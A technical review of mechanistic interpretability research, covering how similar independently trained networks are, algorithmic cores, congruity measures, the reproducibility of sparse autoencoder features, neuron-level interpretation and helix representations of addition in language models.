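At x = 1 and y = 2, the units have activities of 1 and 2 in the original network and 2.12 and 0.71 in the rotated one. Both networks output the correct position. A researcher who recorded single units would find tuning to east and north in the original network and to north-east and north-west in the rotated one. Rotating by any other angle would work equally well, so the task does not determine the tuning of either unit.

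The units that DeepMind's team counted as grid-like were in a linear layer. Without dropout, rotating the layer's activity and adjusting the readout to compensate would have changed the units' rate maps but not the network's output. Dropout makes it matter which units carry the activity, and this may partly explain why the grid-like units depended on it.

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) analysed two-layer linear networks and found that similar activity does not imply similar function, or vice versa. Networks whose output must withstand random changes to the weights have much less freedom and need representations specific to the task. But robustness is a requirement added to the task, so anyone claiming that a task forces a particular representation should state whether they assume it.

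With ReLU units, the readout cannot in general compensate for a rotation of the incoming weights. For example, two units that compute max(0, x) and max(0, y) have activities (1, 0) at position (1, −1) and (2, 0) at position (2, −2), so the readout can distinguish the positions. After a 45° rotation of the incoming weights, both units output 0 at both positions, so no readout can tell the positions apart.

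Reordering the units in a layer of a ReLU network never changes the network's output, as *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) explains. Neither does multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. Both changes preserve the shape of every unit's rate map, so single-unit tuning is more meaningful in ReLU networks than in linear ones. The task still does not determine that tuning, because *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that some ReLU networks can be changed in other ways without affecting their output. Separately trained networks have even more room to differ, because they need to agree only on the inputs that researchers test.

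### Levels of comparison

Researchers can compare networks at several levels, listed here roughly from the most to the least variable between training runs:

| Level | A common measure | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | cosine similarity of the weights | that two networks differ only in the order of their units |
| Single units | correlation between the best-matching units | information spread over many units |
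| Subspaces | angles between the directions that matter for the task | the same information in other directions |
| Geometry | canonical correlation analysis (CCA) | whether the network uses the activity |
| Dynamics | fixed points and eigenvalues | how units encode each state |
| Algorithm | interchange interventions | other algorithms that pass the same test |

CCA finds weighted sums of units in each network that correlate as strongly as possible, so rotating or stretching either network's activations doesn't change the result. A fixed point is a pattern of activity that stays the same until new input arrives. In an interchange intervention, researchers copy part of a network's internal state from its run on one input into its run on another, then check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts.

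### Algorithmic cores

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, argues that interpretability researchers should study what survives across training runs instead of the circuits of one network. An algorithmic core is a small subspace of a layer's activity that is both sufficient and necessary for a task. The extraction method has four steps:

1. Record the layer's activity on many inputs in a table H, with the average subtracted. Compute how strongly each relevant output responds to a small change in each unit, and collect these sensitivities in a table J.
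2. Take the singular value decomposition HJᵀ = UΣVᵀ. It ranks directions highly if the activity varies along them and the output is sensitive to them. Multiplying the leading columns of U by Hᵀ gives directions in activity space that span the core.
3. Keep only the core and check that performance survives. Then remove only the core and check that performance falls to about chance.
4. Describe what the core does, for example by fitting a matrix A that predicts its next state, z(t + 1) ≈ A z(t). The eigenvalues of A give the rates at which patterns fade and rotate, and they do not depend on the choice of coordinates.

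Schiffman first trained three one-layer transformers from different seeds to predict a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. Each of the chain's four symbols repeated with probability 0.75 and was otherwise followed by the next symbol in a fixed cycle. The trained weights had almost nothing in common, but each 64-dimensional layer contained a three-dimensional core. Accuracy stayed at 0.748 when only the core was kept and fell to between 0.24 and 0.26 when it was removed (chance is 0.25).

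The three cores were nearly orthogonal, with overlaps of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale where identical subspaces score 1, but their canonical correlations averaged about 0.99. Apart from a trivial eigenvalue, the chain has eigenvalues of 0.75 ± 0.25i and 0.5. The fitted matrices had eigenvalues of 0.75 ± 0.25i and 0.48 to 0.51.

The low overlap is what we would expect by chance. Two random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space have an expected overlap of 3/64, or about 0.05, and nothing in training links a given direction in one network to the same direction in another. High correlations can also arise without training. In a control with twelve networks, Schiffman found correlations of 0.90, 0.79 and 0.45 between cores from untrained networks, an average of 0.71. Only the third correlation, which was 0.95 for trained cores, clearly distinguished trained from untrained networks.

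The matching eigenvalues are weak evidence that the networks perform the same calculation. If a core records the current symbol, its state changes as the symbols do, and the fitted matrix must have the chain's eigenvalues whatever coordinates the core uses. Each new symbol comes from the data, so the matrix describes how the data change, not a calculation by the network. The experiment does show that every network keeps a clean record of the current symbol. The task requires that record, but it also left the networks few alternatives.

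Modular addition allows more variation between networks. Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers with n = 53 and fitted a matrix that maps the core's average state for one answer to its average state for the next. When the networks grokked, around epoch 800, the eigenvalues moved onto the unit circle, so adding 1 rotated the core's state without shrinking it. The rotation frequencies differed between networks.

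Even within one network, the size of the core changed during training. Under continued weight decay, it grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions by epoch 20,000, but it stayed compact if Schiffman switched weight decay off soon after grokking. As the core grew, Schiffman had to remove more dimensions to bring accuracy down to chance, but the number sufficient for the task barely changed. The network had therefore acquired spare copies of the computation.

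A penalty meant to simplify a network can spread its computation across more frequencies, because the penalty applies to squared weights. If one frequency contributes 1, the penalty is 1² = 1. If 26 frequencies contribute 1/26 each, the total contribution is the same but the penalty is 26 × (1/26)² = 1/26. (This assumes that the frequencies use separate weights and are equally useful.) This account also predicts that networks grok sooner with stronger weight decay and with larger n, and the measured delays fit both predictions closely. The size of a core therefore depends on the modeller's choice of penalty and training time.

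The rotation test also becomes easier to pass as the core grows. In general, 53 points centred on their mean span 52 dimensions, and a single matrix can then move each point to the next, whatever order the points are put in. That matrix's eigenvalues always lie on the unit circle, so finding nearly all 26 possible rotations in a core of about 50 dimensions is weak evidence of a mechanism. The result at grokking is stronger evidence, because the cores were smaller and Schiffman tested the matrix on steps left out of the fit.

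### Cores in six language models

Schiffman then applied the method to six language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters: three sizes of GPT-2, plus LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. After a phrase such as "The key to the cabinets", a model must choose a verb that agrees with "key". The score was the probability that a model favours plural verbs more after a plural subject than after a singular one, so 0.5 is chance.

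A single direction late in each network controlled the choice of verb. Keeping only that direction gave scores of at least 0.91, removing it gave at most 0.25, and reversing it gave at most 0.10. For example, after "The key next to the cabinets", reversal cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Scores far below 0.5 after removal mean that the remaining activity favoured the wrong verb, probably because it still carried the grammatical number of the second noun, which was always the opposite of the subject's.

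The prompts' positions along this direction correlated at 0.92 to 0.97 between GPT-2 models and 0.62 to 0.94 between model families. Much of this correlation is unavoidable, since any two models that distinguish singular from plural will separate the same prompts. The correlations remained positive after Schiffman controlled for whether each noun was singular or plural, which is better evidence that the models have more in common than giving the right answer.

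Indirect object identification takes several steps. The model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Reversing a core at the final word reversed the answer, but removing that core left the behaviour largely intact. Schiffman had to add a core at the repeated name to find a pair that was also necessary for the behaviour. Each pair had between 16 and 143 dimensions in total. On new sentences and names, keeping only the pair preserved the answers, and removing it lowered the score to between 0.53 and 0.69.

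Schiffman also fitted a matrix that predicts the final word's core from the repeated name's core. When Schiffman replaced the repeated name's state with the state from a matching sentence that had the other answer, the matrix fitted to that model explained 77% of the change at the final word. A matrix fitted to another model, converted using linear maps between the cores, explained 60% on average, and about 0% when Schiffman shuffled the alignment. This is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the correlations, because the matrix predicted the effect of an intervention that wasn't used to fit it. However, the test covers only one link in the computation, and the models may differ elsewhere, since their core sizes vary ninefold.

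### Comparing networks without interpreting them

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tests whether two networks share an interpretation, meaning an algorithm that explains their behaviour, without first identifying that algorithm. Sun and Toneva treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Since nobody can list all such networks, they generate variants of each network by changing components that play no part in the task. If two networks share an interpretation, each network's activity should be no closer to its own variants' activity than to the other network's.

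In each of n rounds, the method makes this comparison once from each network's side. If s is the number of times that a network's own variant is closer, then

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

When the two groups are indistinguishable, each comparison is equally likely to go either way, so s/n is about 1 and congruity is close to 1. When a network's own variants are always closer, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0.

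The formula can also give a false match. Suppose one network's variants are nearly identical and the other's vary widely. The first network may then be closer to its own variant than to the other network's in every comparison, and the second in none, which again makes s/n equal to 1. Reporting the results for each network separately would reveal this.

To calibrate the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six transformer programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sort the list and two count its entries. Sun and Toneva generated 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between variants of the same program, averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs, and was 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The method therefore distinguished networks known to use different algorithms, even though their outputs were nearly the same. Few similarity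 measures have been tested this way.

On indirect object identification, average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family of language models and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but 0.13 between the two. Earlier circuit studies had also found that the two families solve the task differently. These findings may be compatible with Schiffman's result that GPT-2 shares a mechanism with three other families, because Schiffman did not test Pythia, and two cores can share a link even if the rest of their circuits differ. Extracting cores from Pythia would show whether the two methods disagree.

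Sun and Toneva's method still depends on someone having found the circuit, because it requires specifying which components to leave alone. Their theory also implies that similar activity is less informative about very abstract interpretations, which many dissimilar networks can implement.

### One solution or many in recurrent networks

In 2019, evidence from recurrent networks suggested that dynamics vary less than geometry across independently trained networks. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, varying the architecture, activation function, size, weight penalty and seed. One task was to remember the latest value, +1 or −1, on each of three channels. Networks of every type stored the eight possible memories as eight stable fixed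 points, arranged like the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points between them routed activity from one memory to another.

The geometry of the activity depended much more on architecture and activation function. On a task that required adding up a noisy signal, trained ReLU networks resembled untrained ReLU networks more than they resembled trained tanh networks. A high similarity score can therefore reflect a shared activation function instead of a shared solution.

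The agreement on fixed points also has limits. Maheswaranathan and colleagues excluded networks whose number of fixed points differed from the most common one. Fewer than 10% of networks were excluded, but they were the most likely to have different dynamics. All the networks were also trained by gradient descent, which favours simple solutions, so their agreement could come from the training method.

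Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, penalized similarity between networks to test whether they would solve the same task differently. They first trained 40 standard networks to add up whichever of two noisy signals a cue selects. All 40 found the usual solution, in which activity moves along a line of fixed points for each cue. They then trained further networks with a penalty that increased the better their activity linearly predicted a standard network's activity, excluding the part needed for the output.

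The new networks still solved the task, but their activity oscillated and no longer moved along fixed points. On the three-channel memory task, similar networks held their memories without stable fixed points. Some alternative solutions outperformed the standard ones under difficult conditions outside the training range. The task therefore did not require the fixed points found in the 2019 study, although they may remain a good prediction for networks trained in the usual way.

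The form of the penalty mattered because, under several common similarity measures, a network could have kept the standard solution in a small part of its activity and pushed the score towards zero by filling the rest with irrelevant patterns. On such measures, neither a low score nor a high one proves whether two networks use the same solution.

In *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) studied which requirements select which solutions. Their linear network receives a number and must output it after a delay. For a network with 100 units, this imposes one equation on 10,000 recurrent weights. The solution with the smallest weights holds the number in one persistent pattern of activity. Solutions with very little activity pass the number through a long chain of patterns that grow towards the moment of output, which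 makes these solutions sensitive to noise. Their highest-variance patterns were not the ones that most influenced the output, so a search for the largest patterns could miss the mechanism.

Some tasks yield several solutions even without a special penalty. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reported qualitatively different solutions among networks with identical hyperparameters, though they fell into only a handful of classes. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) trained 20 networks to switch between four rhythms on command. In every run, the slowest rhythm had its own population of neurons. The overlap between the populations for the three faster rhythms varied, as did the way each network switched between a given pair. To switch, a network could change which neurons were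 active, shift their average activity, or change their relative timing so that some rhythms cancelled in the output. A study of one run could have found a real mechanism that described the other 19 poorly.

### Many explanations of one network

Even a single network can have several explanations that pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to list nearly every candidate explanation.

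One study found 85 circuits, or parts of a network, that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent readings of its units as logic gates. The study also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly under interchange interventions, in 159 ways altogether.

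XOR has only four possible inputs, so each unit has few distinct activity levels and many logic gates fit them. Consistent with this, the number of explanations fell as the team trained networks on up to four gates at once. But larger networks had more explanations. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. A network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

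These numbers do not mean that every explanation is equally good. Méloux and colleagues tested whether each circuit was sufficient on its own, not whether the network needed it. Schiffman's removal test is stricter, but it might reject two circuits that duplicate each other even though the network uses both. Uniqueness matters if researchers want to say which algorithm the network runs, though Méloux and colleagues note that it may not matter for only predicting or controlling behaviour.

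### What would count as different

Schiffman recommends using invariants to separate what is essential in a network from accidents of training. An invariant is informative only to the extent that it rules out differences between networks. CCA treats networks as equivalent if a linear map connects their activity. A researcher who also allows nonlinear maps will count more networks as equivalent, and one who sets no limit on the maps will count all of them as equivalent.

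In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, some map will match any network to any algorithm under interchange interventions. In their experiments, flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on indirect object identification in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Using only linear maps avoids this problem, but it assumes that networks encode information linearly. They also found that the maps needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed, so the complexity of a map can provide information that its accuracy does not.

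To show that networks share a mechanism, a measure must be able to detect a different way of solving the same task. Congruity passed such a test with sorting and counting programs, and fixed-point analysis distinguishes the standard recurrent networks from the oscillating ones. The rotations in Schiffman's modular-addition cores pass only a weaker test. They rule out memorisation, but the clock and pizza algorithms both end with the sum on a circle, so a core taken late in the network would rotate with either algorithm. The scores for nearly opposite inputs would distinguish the two.

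## How the analysis tool shapes what is found

A researcher who compares two networks has to decide which maps between them to allow. Studying a single network involves a similar choice of units for describing its activity. The grid-cell studies used the network's own units, but many researchers who study language models use a learned dictionary, which has its own architecture, penalty and seed.

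### What a sparse autoencoder assumes

Researchers turned to dictionaries because single neurons in language models seemed to respond to unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, giving each concept a direction in the space of activity instead of its own neuron. The directions overlap, but they interfere little if few concepts are active at once. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an early demonstration in which Anthropic trained a small network to store 400 features with only 30 neurons.

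A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It takes the recorded activity x of one layer, turns it into a long list of numbers z, most of them zero, and rebuilds x as a weighted sum of dictionary directions d₁ to d_m:

z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + c

Here W, b and c are learned weights and offsets. Training minimises the average of

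‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets their balance. The directions have a fixed length of one, since the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the directions. Each entry of z, together with its direction, is a feature. A dictionary often has 16 to 64 times as many features as the layer has dimensions.

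The formula assumes that concepts are directions, combine by addition, and are present only a few at a time. A concept represented as a circle violates the first assumption. For example, a layer might represent the time of year as a point on a circle of radius 1. A simple dictionary for this circle has four directions: east, north, west and south. The point at 30° is 0.87 east plus 0.5 north. A researcher who inspected the features one by one would find four concepts, each active for half the year, although the network represents a single angle.

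The penalty is also lower when the circle is cut more finely. With the best weights, the sum of z averages 1.27 for four directions and about 1.02 for twelve, for the same circle. If the points fill the circle evenly, turning all the directions by the same angle doesn't change the average loss, so only the random starting weights determine where the cuts fall. Seven separate points, such as the days of the week, would fix the cuts, because a direction through each point brings the sum down to exactly 1. But the order of the days would appear only in the angles between features, not in the list of features.

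*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes two ways for a dictionary to recover such a shape. Standard SAEs are built for the first, which is to supply a group of directions whose combinations contain the shape, as the four directions do. The second is to place landmarks along the shape.

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, identified the assumptions built into different encoders by examining the region of activity space in which a feature can be active. With a ReLU encoder, that region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU adds a learned threshold but keeps the flat boundary. A TopK encoder keeps only the k largest entries of z, so it uses the same number of features for every input. The team also designed an encoder called SpaDE, which uses distances from learned prototypes, and tested all four on artificial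 clusters of points that stood in for concepts. A feature's F1 score for a concept is 1 if the feature is active for all of that concept's points and no others.

| Encoder | Assumed arrangement of concepts | Result on artificial clusters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU, JumpReLU | a flat boundary separates each one from the rest | F1 of 1 where such a boundary existed, at most 0.5 where it did not |
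| TopK | separated by angle, all with the same number of dimensions | error below 20% only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension |
| SpaDE | separated by distance | F1 of 1 in both boundary cases |

These results show that the encoder limits what a dictionary can find, but they do not show which encoder suits a language model. The team chose the two properties that make the clusters difficult and designed SpaDE to handle both. Each point also belonged to only one concept, whereas SAEs are meant for activity in which several concepts occur together. SpaDE also gave the most concept-specific features on a real vision model, but the classes there were again mutually exclusive.

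### The same activity with different seeds

If a dictionary recovers the network's own features, retraining it from a different random seed should recover the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK dictionaries of 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. They then paired the features one to one to maximize overall similarity, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

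Only 42% of the features were shared between dictionaries trained with different random seeds. For dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. Chance cannot explain the matches, because the best of 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically reach a similarity of only about 0.15 to a given feature. Something in the network's activity therefore determines part of the dictionary, though the seed influences the rest.

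Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more dictionaries, and about 35% of a dictionary's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features were as easy to interpret as the shared ones. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given that description could predict well where the feature was active, so a researcher who had trained only one dictionary would have had no reason to doubt the feature.

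Overlap depended on the modeller's settings. It fell with more features and with a larger k, and rose with longer training. ReLU dictionaries with the sparsity penalty described above were steadier than TopK ones, which helps reconcile the result with earlier studies that found over 90% overlap in GPT-2 using smaller ReLU dictionaries.

The circle accounts for some of this, but probably not much. Two ways of cutting the circle into four can differ by at most 45°, a similarity of 0.71, so their features would narrowly pass as shared. Orphans would appear if the two dictionaries gave the circle different numbers of features, or if the structure had more dimensions and so more room to rotate. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the loss levelled off early in training, while the dictionary's directions were still near their random starting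 values. This suggests another cause, since dictionaries that start in different places would then end in different places. Longer training would bring them closer together, as Paulo and Belrose found.

Several groups have tried to make dictionaries more consistent. Luke Marks and colleagues trained two TopK dictionaries together and forced them to align. Thomas Fel and colleagues designed the Archetypal SAE for stability. Hindupur and colleagues, responding to a concern that dictionary directions stray from the data, added a penalty that pulls active prototypes towards it. The resulting agreement is partly a product of these constraints. In the extreme case, a dictionary whose directions stay fixed at one set of random values is perfectly reproducible but has learned no directions. A shared seed may have had a similar effect on a published comparison. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google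 DeepMind that every dictionary in its public Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed, so another group's success in matching features between neighbouring layers probably depends on that shared seed.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that a dictionary's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. A dictionary can also be reproducible and wrong. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activity from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and configured each dictionary for that number. When some directions occurred far more often than others, as in real text, three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The dictionaries found mostly the common directions, so dictionaries trained with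 different seeds could agree well simply because they missed the same rare ones.

### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

A grid score means little without the score of smoothed noise for comparison. The corresponding control for a dictionary is an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. In one version, they replaced every weight with random numbers with the same mean and spread as the original weights. Another kept the trained word embeddings and randomised the rest, and a third was the network before training.

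Readability was measured automatically. A language model wrote a description of each feature from examples, then judged from the description alone whether highlighted words in new examples activate the feature. In the larger models, features from trained and randomised networks got similar scores. The scores dropped to near chance only in a further control, which gave each word a new random embedding every time it occurred.

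Features in random networks may be readable because a random network still gives the same word the same starting activity each time, and some of that activity survives the random layers. A dictionary can therefore find a feature for a particular word even if the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues checked how many different words activated each feature. In trained networks, the features covered a wider range of words in later layers, while in randomised networks they stayed tied to one word or a few. So trained networks do contain more than random ones, but the average readability score does not reflect the difference.

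The result does not hold in every setting. In the smallest Pythia models, trained networks scored clearly higher than random ones. An earlier study of chess models also found that dictionaries extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that useful chess concepts, unlike words, need not be rare in the data.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the network. They froze either the encoder or the directions at random values, or let the directions move only as long as their similarity to the starting values stayed at 0.8 or more. On a layer of Gemma-2-2B, these restricted dictionaries scored almost as well as fully trained ones:

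| Test | Restricted | Fully trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated readability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits of the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The partly frozen version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can have 36% of its squared length in a new direction, enough for a similarity of 0.6 to a direction that was at right angles to the starting value. Its good scores therefore do not show that learning is unnecessary. However, a dictionary can pass all four tests while its directions remain mostly random, so passing them is weak evidence that it has found the network's own features.

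### Single neurons as the alternative

Some researchers now propose interpreting neurons directly, without a dictionary. Older evidence against this seemed strong. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, a rater at Anthropic scored neurons in a one-layer language model for interpretability on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0. An OpenAI project the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

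In October 2026, Cammarata, who had started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. One argument concerns InceptionV1, the image model behind much of the early work, in which almost none of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. When Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same, 99% to 100% of them were. Superposition explains hard-to-interpret neurons by a shortage of neurons, but the retrained model had no more neurons than the original. The task and data had not changed either, so the readability of single neurons depends partly on the modeller's choice of architecture.

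Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and about 7% have two related jobs. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activity. Many apparent mixtures of jobs come from growth during training. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata describes the audits as preliminary and says the estimate depends on how one treats weak activity and what counts as one job. The definition of one job matters most, because someone who knows how a neuron grew can usually describe its responses as related.

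Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire, instead tested whether descriptions of neurons predict their activity. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word through only a few of its many subnetworks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those subnetworks to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. A judge model used short descriptions of neurons to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, but the comparison passages were random text, which is easy to rule out. More impressively, agents could use the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

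A neuron can also have varied inputs and a consistent output. In a language model, each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activity, to the running total that later layers read. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, therefore examined what neurons contribute to that total. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in questions about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" in both. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

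This measurement tests whether a neuron contributes more than one concept at once, so it does not contradict the older observation that neurons respond to unrelated inputs. A neuron that contributes one concept in legal texts and another in recipes would pass. The measurement relies on the Jacobian lens, which uses an average of the model's sensitivities to translate activity into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noisy positions in the text corrupt this average and that discarding them makes the lens more reliable.

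Other comparisons suggest that dictionaries add less than researchers had assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that units the model already has are nearly as interpretable as SAE features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on practical tasks and found that they steered models about as well as trained methods but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

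The most direct reply so far to the claim of sparsity, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token if the loss may rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Larger models therefore need a smaller share of their neurons but are harder to describe in full. In Goodfire's own model, counting a subnetwork that is always on raises the share kept under Goodfire's rule from 7.8% to about 18%. The reply does not test the 90% estimate, which concerns what each neuron does, not how many are needed.

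When neurons are interpreted directly, the results don't depend on a dictionary's random seed, but they still depend on the network's, because separate training runs can divide the same computation among neurons differently. Finding readable neurons in every network therefore doesn't suggest that the task requires them unless the same neurons appear each time.

### Unstable but effective, stable but idle

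A feature can differ from run to run and still control what a network does. In the circle example, suppose one dictionary has features pointing east, north, west and south, and another has the same features turned by 45°. To move the activity from east to north, a researcher with the first dictionary turns "east" down and "north" up. With the second, the researcher turns "south-east" down and "north-west" up and leaves "north-east" alone. Both edits produce the same activity and output, so the features in both dictionaries are effective controls, even though they are not the network's own units.

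Such a feature can support claims about one network, for example that changing the feature will alter a particular behaviour, but not the claim that other networks contain it or that the dictionary is complete. Completeness matters for safety because some researchers hoped to verify that a model will never lie by checking all its features. If a third of a dictionary's features are missing from eight others, then failing to find a deception feature in one dictionary is poor evidence that the model has none.

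The causal claim also needs limits, because a direction's effect at one strength need not reveal its effect at another, whether the direction is a neuron's fixed output vector or an SAE feature. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt optimised the vector to do this, so ordinary features may behave more simply.

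A feature can also recur in every run without serving any function in the network. The single-word features of random networks are likely examples. They come from the text, so a run with a new seed should find many of them again, but they serve no purpose in producing a random network's output. In the standard position-tracking networks, Redman and colleagues found high-scoring grid units with every seed they tried, but removing the top 5% was not clearly more harmful than removing random units. Such stability supports claims about the data or the shape of the activity, not about how the network computes its answer.

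A feature that both recurs across runs and has an effect is better evidence than a feature with only one of these properties, but only if the runs differ in more than their seed, because dictionaries of the same design share the same assumptions. For example, a hundred TopK runs with the same k will all assign k features to every input.

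## Toy findings tested in language models

Small networks trained on modular addition mostly represent numbers as angles on circles. If addition requires this representation, a language model that can add should contain it too, even though it wasn't trained specifically to do arithmetic.

### Ordinary addition

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for circles in three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models had to add two numbers between 0 and 99. The activity for a number a fitted a line combined with four circles:

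h(a) ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Here C is a fitted matrix, and T is the period, the number of steps in one full turn. A line and a circle together form a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call this code a generalised helix.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" used interchange interventions to test whether GPT-J adds numbers by representing them as a helix. Inserting the model's real activity for the correct first number into its run on another problem raised the correct answer's score by 8.34. Inserting the activity predicted by the helix formula raised it by 7.21, while a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no comparable effect. This is good evidence that the model uses the helix when it adds and does not merely contain it.

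The toy result therefore carried over, but with different periods. The frequencies in toy networks varied between training runs, while these match the decimal system. The sum 6 + 8 shows what each circle contributes:

| Period | Angle of 6 | Angle of 8 | Sum of angles | What it shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | the answer is even |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | it ends in 4 or 9 |
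| 10 | 216° | 288° | 144° | it ends in 4 |
| 100 | 21.6° | 28.8° | 50.4° | it is 14, or 114 |

The largest circle would almost be enough on its own, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it. The smaller circles separate them much better.

Because a helix for the sum appears before the answer, Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the clock algorithm. But the pizza algorithm also ends with the sum on a circle, so the helix does not rule it out, and they could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one. They traced the individual components only in GPT-J, and the helix for the sum explained less of Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour.

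### Months, weekdays and hours

"What month is six months after August?" is a modular addition problem. Language models also represent the twelve months on a circle, so one would naturally expect them to solve it as toy models do, by rotating August, at 240°, by 180° to reach February.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B adds months as base-10 numbers rather than as positions on a circle. Asked which month is six months after August, the model treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers. Using interchange interventions, they found that the model combines the month with the number of months to add in layer 18, at the last token of the question. (A token is a piece of text, often a word, that the model reads as one unit.) They could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers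 22 to 25. The model uses the same adding mechanism for weekdays and hours.

Three kinds of intervention support this account:

- **From sums to calendars.** Copying the relevant state from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". This worked at least 40% of the time for all three calendars, and for months about as often as the model answers correctly without intervention.
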